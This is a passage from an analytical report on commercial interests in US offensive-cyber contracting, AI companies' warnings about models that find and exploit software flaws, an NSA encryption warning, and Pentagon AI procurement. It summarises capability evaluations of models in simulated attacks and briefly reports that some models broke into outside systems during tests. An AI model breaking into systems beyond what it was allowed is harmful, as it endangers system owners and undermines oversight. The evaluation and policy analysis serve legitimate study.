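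Large security companies have another reason for caution, because they depend on foreign customers' trust. Palo Alto Networks, where Lin worked before he founded Twenty, sells products that inspect the traffic on customers' networks around the world. If it also hacked for the US government, a bank in Brazil or a ministry in Germany would have good reason to worry that those products could be used against it. In 2024 the United States banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky over a similar concern, that the Russian government might use it for spying or sabotage. Twenty has far less to lose, because its main customer is the US government.

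The companies' disagreement therefore follows their commercial interests quite closely. A start-up that sells only to the government sees a new market, while a global vendor sees a risk to its existing one. Either side could still be right about the danger, but Palo Alto's caution deserves as much scepticism as Twenty's confidence.

Law firms also have a commercial interest in the memorandum. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) told security firms and defence contractors that it might bring them new business, and Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* predicted that it could create an industry of offensive cyber contractors. Both also warned of the risks. Cooper and colleagues at the law firm Jenner & Block advised interested companies to "move quickly" to tell the administration what they needed. Lawyers can charge clients for advice whether or not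 those clients join the program, so they have little reason to take a side, although they benefit if the question seems complicated.

### Wrong targets, retaliation and pay by results

Criminals often work through hijacked computers, so a company that traces an attack to a server in Poland may have found the gang, or a dentist whose computer the gang is using. Supporters reply that officials will check every proposal. Joshua Steinman, who ran cyber policy at the White House in Trump's first term, told WNYC that he trusted them to be "very measured" at the start. How much their review protects bystanders depends on whether they have the staff to check targets themselves, because approval adds little if it relies on the company's own evidence.

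It can be just as hard to tell a criminal gang from a foreign government, because some gangs work for a state part of the time and some state hackers in China commit crimes on the side. The memorandum excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, which is narrower than the ban on attacking groups associated with a state that CSIS describes. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless they have clear intelligence that it isn't. A Russian gang that takes occasional orders from Moscow would therefore be a permitted target, and Moscow might not treat an attack on it as police work.

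A state could retaliate against the company that carried out an operation. Gary Brown, a former senior lawyer at Cyber Command, told Breaking Defense that contractors who run military operations on their own equipment could become legitimate military targets. He also fears that the Senate's plan would weaken the norms that protect civilian infrastructure. Kurt Sanger, a former deputy general counsel at the same command, is less worried. He compares secretly entering a network to a minor trespass and says most American operations would not provoke anyone. Herbert Lin compared such an intrusion to digging a tunnel under a hostile border without sending any troops through. The other side would not think the tunnel was friendly and would have to guess what it was for.

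How companies are paid could make all of this better or worse. Privateers kept a share of what they captured, so they had a reason to chase rich ships rather than dangerous ones. A company that earned a percentage of the cryptocurrency it seized would have the same incentive. It might ignore a gang that attacks hospitals but keeps little money, and pursue a fraudster who has a lot of cryptocurrency and weak passwords. A fee for each operation would encourage companies to propose many of them, and an hourly rate would encourage them to work slowly.

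Another problem is that, under the memorandum, the company finds the target, writes the proposal and earns money by carrying it out. It may also have a commercial agreement with the bank or retailer that the gang robbed, and that client may care more about its own losses than about stopping the most dangerous criminals. The company must disclose such agreements to the programme's managers, but not to the public. Paying a team a fixed salary to work on targets that officials chose would avoid most of these problems, but it would be much like hiring more government hackers.

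Even a well-run programme might not reduce crime much, because gangs have often recovered from police operations against their servers. Arthur Tellis, a former Pentagon staffer now at the Institute for Progress, thinks companies would be better at surveillance than at disruption. CSIS suggests starting with a trial, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This would be safer than attacking datacentres and its results would be easy to measure, but it is also where the government would be most tempted to pay companies a share of what they seize.

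### How much the start-ups stand to gain

Offensive cyber work currently matters most to start-ups and their investors. A $12.6 million contract can keep a young company going for a year or more, whereas Lockheed Martin, with annual sales of more than $70 billion, takes in that much in about an hour and a half. If offensive work grows into a large market, the big contractors will probably want it too.

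Companies would also gain legal immunity. CSIS wants Congress to give those in the programme blanket legal protection at first and review it after a year. Few companies would join without some protection. But if a firm disabled a hospital by mistake and nobody could sue it, either the hospital or American taxpayers would bear the cost. Requiring the government to pay for such mistakes would protect the victims and still leave companies willing to take part, provided the government could recover the money from firms that had ignored their orders.

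Commercial interests in this debate are disclosed inconsistently. Twenty's interest is obvious to anyone who knows what it sells. Breaking Defense gave Moore's university post and former command but mentioned no commercial ties, which may mean that he has none. Several of the former commanders who praised the Senate's plan did so anonymously, so readers cannot check whether they now advise contractors. WNYC introduced Steinman by his old White House job and did not mention that he co-founded Galvanick, a start-up that protects factories from hackers. Its products are defensive, so he may gain nothing from the programme, but listeners could not have judged that without knowing about the company.

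None of the programme's supporters has clearly argued against their own interest. Among its critics, Wysopal comes closest to doing so, because he turned down a possible source of government work. But Veracode's business is finding flaws in customers' software, so it may not have had much to offer.

People without an evident stake are divided. Sanger sees little danger in the Senate's plan and Herbert Lin understands the reasoning behind it, while Brown worries about what it could lead to. CSIS supports the August programme with conditions, but it receives donations from defence contractors. The military does have a shortage of hackers, and as early as 2023 a defence bill proposed using contractors to ease it, so the Senate's limited trial is easy to explain without commercial influence.

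The August programme is harder to explain that way. The FBI already disrupts criminal networks with companies' help, and the government could have spent more on that without letting companies do the hacking. Industry officials saw a draft of the March strategy and the administration asked companies for their views, but Cooper and colleagues could not tell whether the final text reflected any of them. Trump's advisers also had their own reasons for wanting offensive operations. Alexei Bulazel, the senior cyber official on the National Security Council, described the administration as "unapologetic, unafraid to do offensive cyber". Companies that wanted the work were probably asking for what officials already favoured.

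## Warnings about AI hacking from the companies that sell the models

Contractors that want to hack for the government and companies that sell protection both benefit when officials fear hackers. Critics suspected these companies of exaggerating the threat long before AI could hack. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2012) compared warnings of cyber catastrophe with claims about Iraq before the 2003 war and with the supposed "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when Americans overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet. They argued that a military-industrial complex had an interest in predicting a "cyber Katrina", while the public could not check the evidence. A 2011 working-paper version, which Wolraich quoted at the time, warned that a "cyber-industrial complex" might drum up demand for what it sold.

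Brito and Watkins accepted that cybersecurity was important, but wanted a better justification for the growing sums spent on it. *Threat inflation in cybersecurity policy* (2011), a summary of their work, lists journalists, academics and intelligence officials, as well as contractors, among those with motives to inflate threats.

The best-known reply, Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, rejected their conclusions. Later events partly support the critics. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals and NotPetya cost companies billions of dollars. But no cyberattack since has killed people on the scale of Hurricane Katrina.

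Unlike the contractors of 2011, who warned about other people's weapons, AI companies now warn about their own products. These warnings could attract customers but could also lead a government to restrict the products, and both happened to Anthropic in 2026.

### Who could use Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker). Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but selected organisations could use it to fix their software through a programme called Project Glasswing. When it announced the programme, Anthropic argued that the ability to find such flaws would soon spread to people who would misuse it.

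According to Tech Jack Solutions, the 11 founding partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, records most of the later changes.

| When in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | The founding partners and more than 40 other organisations |
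| Between April and June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted partners |
| 9 June | Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos | The general public |
| Later in June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers, after a government directive |
| After that | Mythos 5 | Some American organisations at first, with government approval |
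| December | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists |

Anthropic charged participants in Glasswing $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value if its prices include a profit, and they worked as a free trial for large customers.

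Some partners could make money from Glasswing too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Mythos through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could use a tool that most of their smaller competitors could not buy. But when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the update protects everyone who installs it, including people who never had access to Mythos.

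OpenAI offered a rival, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Outside tests suggested it was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). If so, Anthropic had less reason to describe its own model as exceptional.

### What outsiders measured

The most thorough public check is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, because an attacker needs to do both.

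Epoch measured exploitation by combining about 15 tests into one index, then compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). On Epoch's central estimate, ordinary progress would have produced a model as good at exploitation as Mythos by about November 2026, so Glasswing's members had a head start of roughly seven months.

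Epoch also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two companies' models. Some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several older tests, but harder tests showed a clear gap between them.

Some of the scores in Epoch's index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one test came from the security-testing firm Irregular. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, is more independent. It found a "step up" over earlier models, with the largest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. Epoch notes that Mythos completed the whole attack in one simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. However, Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

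The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, Epoch found that published serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

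The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared Mythos with elite human researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

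Epoch concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that its predecessors had been too. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves engineers' time. A fair test would give old and new models the same code and the same budget.

Mythos 5, a later model, completed 36.7 per cent of runs in Irregular's test of full attacks, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explained that outsiders could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few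 hours on a weaker version of the scheme, while checking the AES result required careful work by experts.

In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Several companies' models had also broken into outside systems during tests that year, and those break-ins are stronger evidence of danger than a test score.

### An advertisement or a sacrifice

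*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's account of Mythos a marketing stunt. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by Marcus, quotes an early sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic was planting seeds "in the hype garden". That complaint was fair in April, but by June the British institute and Epoch had confirmed a large improvement in the model's ability to exploit flaws. Anthropic's main warning was therefore not exaggerated, although its claim of a leap in finding flaws went further than the evidence.

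A warning about AI hacking can be true and still help sell the model. A bank that expects criminals to have a model like Mythos soon has a reason to buy Mythos first. Axios reported that by May, companies and governments around the world were clamouring for access to such models. Governments may also come to depend on Mythos's maker, because nobody else can fully explain or repair the model.

The main evidence against the marketing explanation is that Anthropic gave up sales in April by withholding Mythos from most potential customers. But it released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later, so it mostly delayed the revenue, and it may have gained customers from the publicity in the meantime. If it was short of computing power, the delay cost it even less.

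Anthropic's warnings may also have contributed to a restriction it did not want. In June the administration ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic said the security issue behind the order did not justify it. The company may have been right about that issue, but it played down the danger it had earlier warned of once the government, rather than Anthropic, was deciding who could use the model.

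More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, also asked the administration to lift the order. They wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and argued that defenders should not lose good tools while attackers keep theirs. They had reasons to want the models back, since many of them used such models in their work, and Nvidia was a Glasswing partner that had agreed to invest in Anthropic. But their argument about defenders doesn't depend on those interests.

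### The NSA's case for Mythos

The NSA's more direct argument for using Mythos was that it could find holes in the government's own secure systems before an enemy did. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

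An anonymous official gave a more modest account, according to Finley (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests through Glasswing, and that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Warner's version may have become exaggerated as the story passed from one person to another, even if nobody lied.

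Even the weaker version of the claim supports the NSA's case. If Mythos can find a flaw in a classified network within hours, a Chinese model may soon do the same, and the network's defenders need to find the flaw first. Mythos only has to be better than the tools they have, even if other models can match it.

Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that many agencies wanted Mythos, but the White House, after a setback in its attempt to ban Anthropic's products, gave them no guidance on using it. Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of White House limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency had come to rely on a tool it did not own, and the interruption came from its own government rather than the seller.

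In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). By then the NSA was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. Wide access would make the agency less dependent on Anthropic and let it compare one company's claims with another's products.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

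Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but may take impossibly long to recover them from the result. A shortcut would let someone read messages, forge signatures or get into bank accounts. A large enough quantum computer would make such a shortcut possible for several widely used systems, so governments have been moving to "post-quantum" standards based on different problems.

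*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that from the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to encryption. It says the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers replied that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA called for organisations to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum encryption because of separate discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. The agency did not name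 the companies or the algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, backed the call that day, while the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

Those statements can both be true. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them years later if they find a way to break the encryption, and the NSA said that adversaries were already recording them. A secret that must last ten years therefore needs better protection long before anyone can break today's encryption.

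On 3 December The New York Times reported that weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The next day, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) noted that nobody involved had publicly confirmed or denied the report. VandeHei also reported that the administration had requested a pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

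On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and were not "an immediate threat to the public". The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

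Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that neither the companies nor the government had said which current standards were affected, or whether the discoveries broke them or only weakened the theory behind them. Brito and Watkins made a similar complaint about earlier warnings. Secrecy is easier to justify in this case because publishing the method could help attackers. The NSA also employs people who can check the mathematics, so the companies could not easily have misled the agency.

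### What each side could gain

A pause would have taken the companies out of a field in which their models were advancing quickly. It would also have been awkward because both companies were approaching share sales that Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) called potentially record-breaking. They had to persuade investors that their models were powerful and governments that the models were safe. Saying that their models had found weaknesses in internet encryption, but that nobody needed to panic, served both purposes. The companies could also earn money from the encryption upgrade, since programmers will probably use AI to find and replace old encryption in millions of programs.

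If all the research went through a small team working with the NSA, the agency would learn of new weaknesses early and could use them for spying before anyone fixed them. But in December the NSA urged everyone to upgrade. This advice goes against the interests of at least the half of the agency that breaks codes, because upgrading will eventually stop its own spies from using those weaknesses.

Security vendors did well without having to say much. Cybersecurity shares soared and cryptocurrencies plunged during the week of warnings, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Anyone who knew of the NSA's announcement in advance could have profited, though there is no sign that anyone did.

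Anthropic's interest in selling Mythos was obvious from the start, and it published the terms of Glasswing. Some of its partners' interests were harder to see. For example, Palo Alto Networks, which said that models like Mythos had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, was a founding partner and sells protection against the attacks these models make possible.

Anthropic's limits on Mythos went against its interest for about two months. On 5 December, both companies calmed the public, although frightening it would have served one of their interests. But a frightened public might also have demanded the pause that they wanted to avoid.

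Organisations with less at stake mostly agreed that AI hacking was a serious danger. The British institute has no model to sell. Epoch has done paid work for OpenAI, but its review favoured OpenAI's rival. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, called for urgent government action. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the timeline for AI-driven attacks was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Two months later OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies didn't invent that timeline, although tests of their models had probably influenced the agencies.

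The companies cited Goldwasser, a leading expert, to argue against slowing research. She is not wholly disinterested, because she co-founded Duality Technologies, an encryption company that Schmidt's venture capital firm had backed.

The NSA would probably have called for faster upgrades no matter who had found the weaknesses. The government had been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024, and in March 2026 Google had brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029. Commercial interest better explains the companies' reluctance to announce a pause, though Goldwasser's argument might have led them to the same position even without a commercial interest.

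Outsiders may not be able to judge the next such dispute. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If officials and companies settle these cases in private, nobody else can tell whether a model was withheld because it was dangerous or released because its maker argued well.

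## How the Pentagon buys AI: Palantir, Anduril and the dispute with Anthropic

Officials and AI companies settle many of their disagreements in contracts, which the public rarely sees. In 2025 the Pentagon rewrote its buying rules much as Palantir and Anduril had asked. In 2026 it blacklisted Anthropic for refusing a clause that would have let the armed forces use its models for any legal purpose.

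### Two manifestos

*Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Sankar, 2025) includes the full text of "The Defense Reformation", 18 theses on military purchasing that Sankar had published three months earlier. His main complaint is that the Pentagon is a monopsony, the only buyer in its market. It writes long lists of requirements and often pays "cost-plus", covering a contractor's costs and adding a profit, so a contractor who takes longer earns more. Sankar argues that companies with other customers have left and that those that stayed have had little reason to get cheaper. He allows that cost-plus may suit an aircraft carrier but calls it wrong for 95 per cent of purchases. His best example is SpaceX, which spent 400 million dollars on a rocket that NASA estimated would cost 4 billion.

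Sankar wants military programmes to compete with each other. He wants officials to be able to move money between projects within two months instead of two years, and officers to stay in programme jobs longer than the usual two or three years. Contractors would pay for their own research, and the government would stop building software it could buy.

Some of his evidence is careless. He writes that defence spending "was slashed by 67%" after the Cold War. The budget for buying weapons did fall by about that much from its 1980s peak, but total defence spending fell by only about a third. He also says the country would have only days' worth of ammunition and weapons in a hot war. Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin make the narrower claim that some key munitions would run out within a week in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform* (2025). They have a stake too, since they wrote for Andreessen Horowitz,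 whose co-founder Marc Andreessen was an early investor in Anduril.

Anduril published its own manifesto, "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy", in 2022. According to Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022), the company blamed budgeting rules from the 1960s and asked the Pentagon to give lead contracts to software companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to hold contests between working products instead of written proposals, and to place a real order with the winner soon afterwards. Schimpf (2023), Anduril's chief executive, repeated these demands to a House subcommittee in *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, and said it had "never been easier" for a new company to get money for research or a prototype. By his account, new firms could get in but then had trouble winning orders large enough to sustain them, which weakens the common complaint that the Pentagon was closed to them.

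Palantir and Anduril were asking the Pentagon to adopt a way of buying that matched how they already sold. Palantir licenses software to businesses as well as armies, and Anduril develops weapons with its investors' money and then looks for a buyer. Older contractors would have to change how they do business.

### What the government ordered in 2025

The Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025) is a one-page memorandum that Hegseth signed five weeks after Sankar testified. It made two quick purchasing methods, the Other Transaction agreement and the Commercial Solutions Opening, the Pentagon's default for new software. In a Commercial Solutions Opening, companies propose solutions to a stated problem, and the Pentagon treats whatever it buys as a commercial product. The memorandum also barred Pentagon offices from adding their own restrictions.

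In April the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14265* (2025) extended both preferences to the rest of the Pentagon's purchasing. It also told officials to consider cancelling any major weapons programme more than 15 per cent late or over budget. *Hegseth warns defense companies to get on board with major acquisition transformation* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that in November Hegseth told executives of the largest contractors they would "fade away" if they did not move faster and take on more risk. The Department of War published its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* the same month.

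| What the companies asked for | Who asked | What the government ordered | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy commercial products before commissioning new ones | Both | A "first preference" for commercial solutions | Close |
| Faster and looser contracts | Both | Other Transactions and Commercial Solutions Openings by default for software | Close |
| Large production orders | Anduril | Bigger and longer contracts | Close |
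| Programme leaders who stay longer | Palantir | Longer terms | Close |
| Money that officials can move in two months | Palantir | More freedom to move money without asking Congress | Partial, since Congress controls the budget |
| Budgets for regional commands to buy their own equipment | Palantir | Not among the strategy's listed actions | None |
| Caution about demanding rights to a vendor's software and data | Anduril | Repair manuals in government hands, so that military mechanics need not rely on the maker | Mostly opposite |

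The match is closer than the one between the AI companies' letters and the White House's Action Plan, but it has the same weakness as evidence of influence. Congress created Other Transactions in 1989, and Albon notes in *In the wake of Hegseth’s software memo, experts eye further change* that the methods in the March memorandum had existed for years. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the committee that heard Sankar, had already written a report and a bill on the subject, and Sankar praised both. The Pentagon's strategy repeats Sankar's figure that the number of lead contractors has fallen from 51 to five, but Sankar was citing a 2022 Pentagon report, so the Pentagon may have taken the figure from its own work.

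The strategy proposes to make companies pay if they challenge a contract award and lose. This would have hurt Palantir when it was small. In 2016 it sued the Army for refusing to consider its commercial software, and its victory made much of its later business possible. Under the proposal, a start-up in the same position would risk more by suing.

### Other Transactions and the checks they skip

Under an Other Transaction agreement, officials describe a problem, choose a company and negotiate terms with few fixed rules. If the company's prototype works, the Pentagon can order it in quantity, often without holding another competition. This can save years and allows start-ups to take part even if they have never kept books to the government's standards.

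*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center at New York University, a law and policy institute, describes what the Pentagon gives up in return. These agreements are exempt from the laws that require competition in government contracting, and contractors can keep more of the rights to technology that taxpayers paid for. The agreements are also exempt from the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, which requires contractors without real competition to give the government accurate figures on their costs. The government can judge a fair price by comparing bids when several companies compete, but when there is only one possible seller, it has little to go on except the seller's own accounts.

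The 1962 law was already weak. It exempts commercial products, and Congress has stretched "commercial" to cover products merely similar to those civilians buy. Honeywell doubled the price of a Chinook helicopter engine after it was classed as a commercial item. The parts supplier TransDigm avoided giving certified figures on 95 per cent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made 20.8 million dollars in excess profits. The law originally applied to contracts above 100,000 dollars. Congress raised the threshold to 10 million dollars in 2025, roughly nine times the original after inflation. Toh and Ayoub want to lower it to 750,000 dollars, which would be slightly stricter than the original after inflation.

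Supporters of the new methods reply that such paperwork slows purchases and drives away newcomers. Toh and Ayoub answer that the law requires only figures that a business already has, and that contractors can charge the government for the cost of complying. Their argument is more convincing for Lockheed Martin than for a 30-person company that has never had to separate its costs in the government's way. But most of the money spent through Other Transactions has gone to the big traditional contractors, which often qualify because the rules define "nontraditional" contractor loosely, so the benefit to small firms is a weak defence of the exemption as it works now.

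Speed doesn't guarantee a working product either. In 2021 the Army used an Other Transaction to give Microsoft a contract worth up to 22 billion dollars for augmented-reality headsets, which lay computer images over what a soldier sees. Auditors found that officials had not set basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the device. Most soldiers who tried it reported physical problems. The programme had cost about 1.5 billion dollars by 2023, and Anduril took it over in 2025.

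Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because the Pentagon makes about half of these agreements with groups of companies that bid together, and public records do not always show who belongs to a group or how its members divide the money. Hegseth has also halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons. The strategy calls for fewer managers of testing and more people who carry out tests, which would make sense if the managers did only administrative work. Toh and Ayoub want a larger office instead, because it is the one that can tell Congress when a contractor's tests were too easy.

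### Maven becomes permanent

Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that Google left in 2018, shows how a prototype becomes hard to replace. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, phone locations, radar and other data, and helps commanders choose targets. Maven has become a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a long-term programme with its own budget line. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the system through 2029, almost three times what it first budgeted in 2024.

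In 2025 the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to 10 billion dollars over ten years. The Brennan Center's list of contracts shows 71 million dollars committed under it, less than one per cent of the maximum. A single agreement can bring bulk discounts, but it also makes it easier to keep buying from Palantir than to try another supplier.

The Pentagon has bought licences for the Maven system as a commercial product, although few civilian customers need software that handles classified data and picks targets. The new rules look weakest here because Sankar's case for them depends on competition, and little competition is left once thousands of officers have learned one system and other companies have built their products to work with it. Sankar is relaxed about this danger and argues in one of his theses that attempts to prevent dependence on a vendor in advance will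 fail. He recommends that the Pentagon instead start with several competing companies whose products work together, which is good advice for a new programme but comes too late for Maven.

Maven's usefulness in combat is also hard for outsiders to judge. Military leaders say it has greatly shortened the time needed to find and strike a target. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software recognised a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent in snow, while soldiers managed 84 per cent. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven's current performance, but they do support continued independent testing.

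### Who moved between the companies and the government

Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary since September 2025, oversees its business operations and purchasing strategy. He promised to give up his remaining stock in Anduril, where he had been a senior director, and to stay out of most matters that affect the company's finances. These commitments address the risk that he might steer a contract to Anduril, but, as with Schmidt's national commission, they leave him free to shape general rules that favour companies like it.

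In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a special reserve unit: Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and a former OpenAI research chief. They advise on how soldiers should use AI. The Army says they will have no part in contracts with private companies, but an officer who has heard from Sankar how AI should work in battle may well want products like Palantir's.

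People have also moved from Congress to defence companies. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who led the subcommittee that heard Schimpf's 2023 testimony, left Congress the next year and became head of Palantir's defence business. Christian Brose ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee before he joined Anduril. As the company's chief strategy officer, Brose (2024) told a House committee in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* that the defence industry had failed to keep up with the times.

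In his testimony, Schimpf supported his argument by quoting a witness who had told the same subcommittee that the military needed large numbers of small, cheap, autonomous machines. A footnote identifies the witness as Chris Brose, author of *The Kill Chain*, but does not mention that Brose worked for Schimpf.

Contractors can also gain influence through think tanks. The Hudson Institute in Washington has made Sankar a trustee and introduced him as one at a public event about the new administration's security team.

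### How much the two companies have grown

Palantir took in $903 million from defence contracts in the 2025 fiscal year and Anduril $912 million, by the Brennan Center's count, while Lockheed Martin took in $76 billion. But in a typical year since 2016, Anduril's defence revenue grew by 143 per cent, the fastest rate among the 100 largest contractors, and Palantir's grew by 54 per cent, the fifth fastest. *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (Rumage, 2026) reports that Anduril has since won a deal that could reach $20 billion.

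Palantir and Anduril spent far less on lobbying than Lockheed in 2025, but more relative to their defence revenue. Lockheed spent 11.7 million dollars, or less than two cents for every 100 dollars of defence revenue. Palantir spent 4.4 million, or about 49 cents, and Anduril spent 1.7 million, or about 19 cents. Palantir's figure overstates its defence lobbying, because its lobbyists also work on its business with civilian agencies. Still, both companies have more to gain from a change in the rules than from any one contract. In February 2026 investors valued Palantir at 324 billion dollars, more than four of the five biggest traditional contractors, so they almost certainly expected its sales to keep growing fast.

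### The clause that Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI Other Transaction agreements worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses for their models. Anthropic also supplied Claude for classified work through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows a later court opinion.

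These limits still allowed a great deal of military work, and the surveillance limit protected only Americans. Toh and Ayoub report that the armed forces used Claude in the attack on Venezuela in January 2026, and that in February they used it to analyse intelligence and identify targets for strikes on Iran.

In January Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. The company refused on the 26th, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated basic rights. Hegseth and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives for ideological reasons, and Trump banned its products across the government.

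On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had never used this label against an American company in such a dispute. Three days later its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days. The long deadline suggests that officials did not fear sudden sabotage, though it may also show how much they relied on Claude. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, so the company could have lost many customers who had nothing to do with the original contract.

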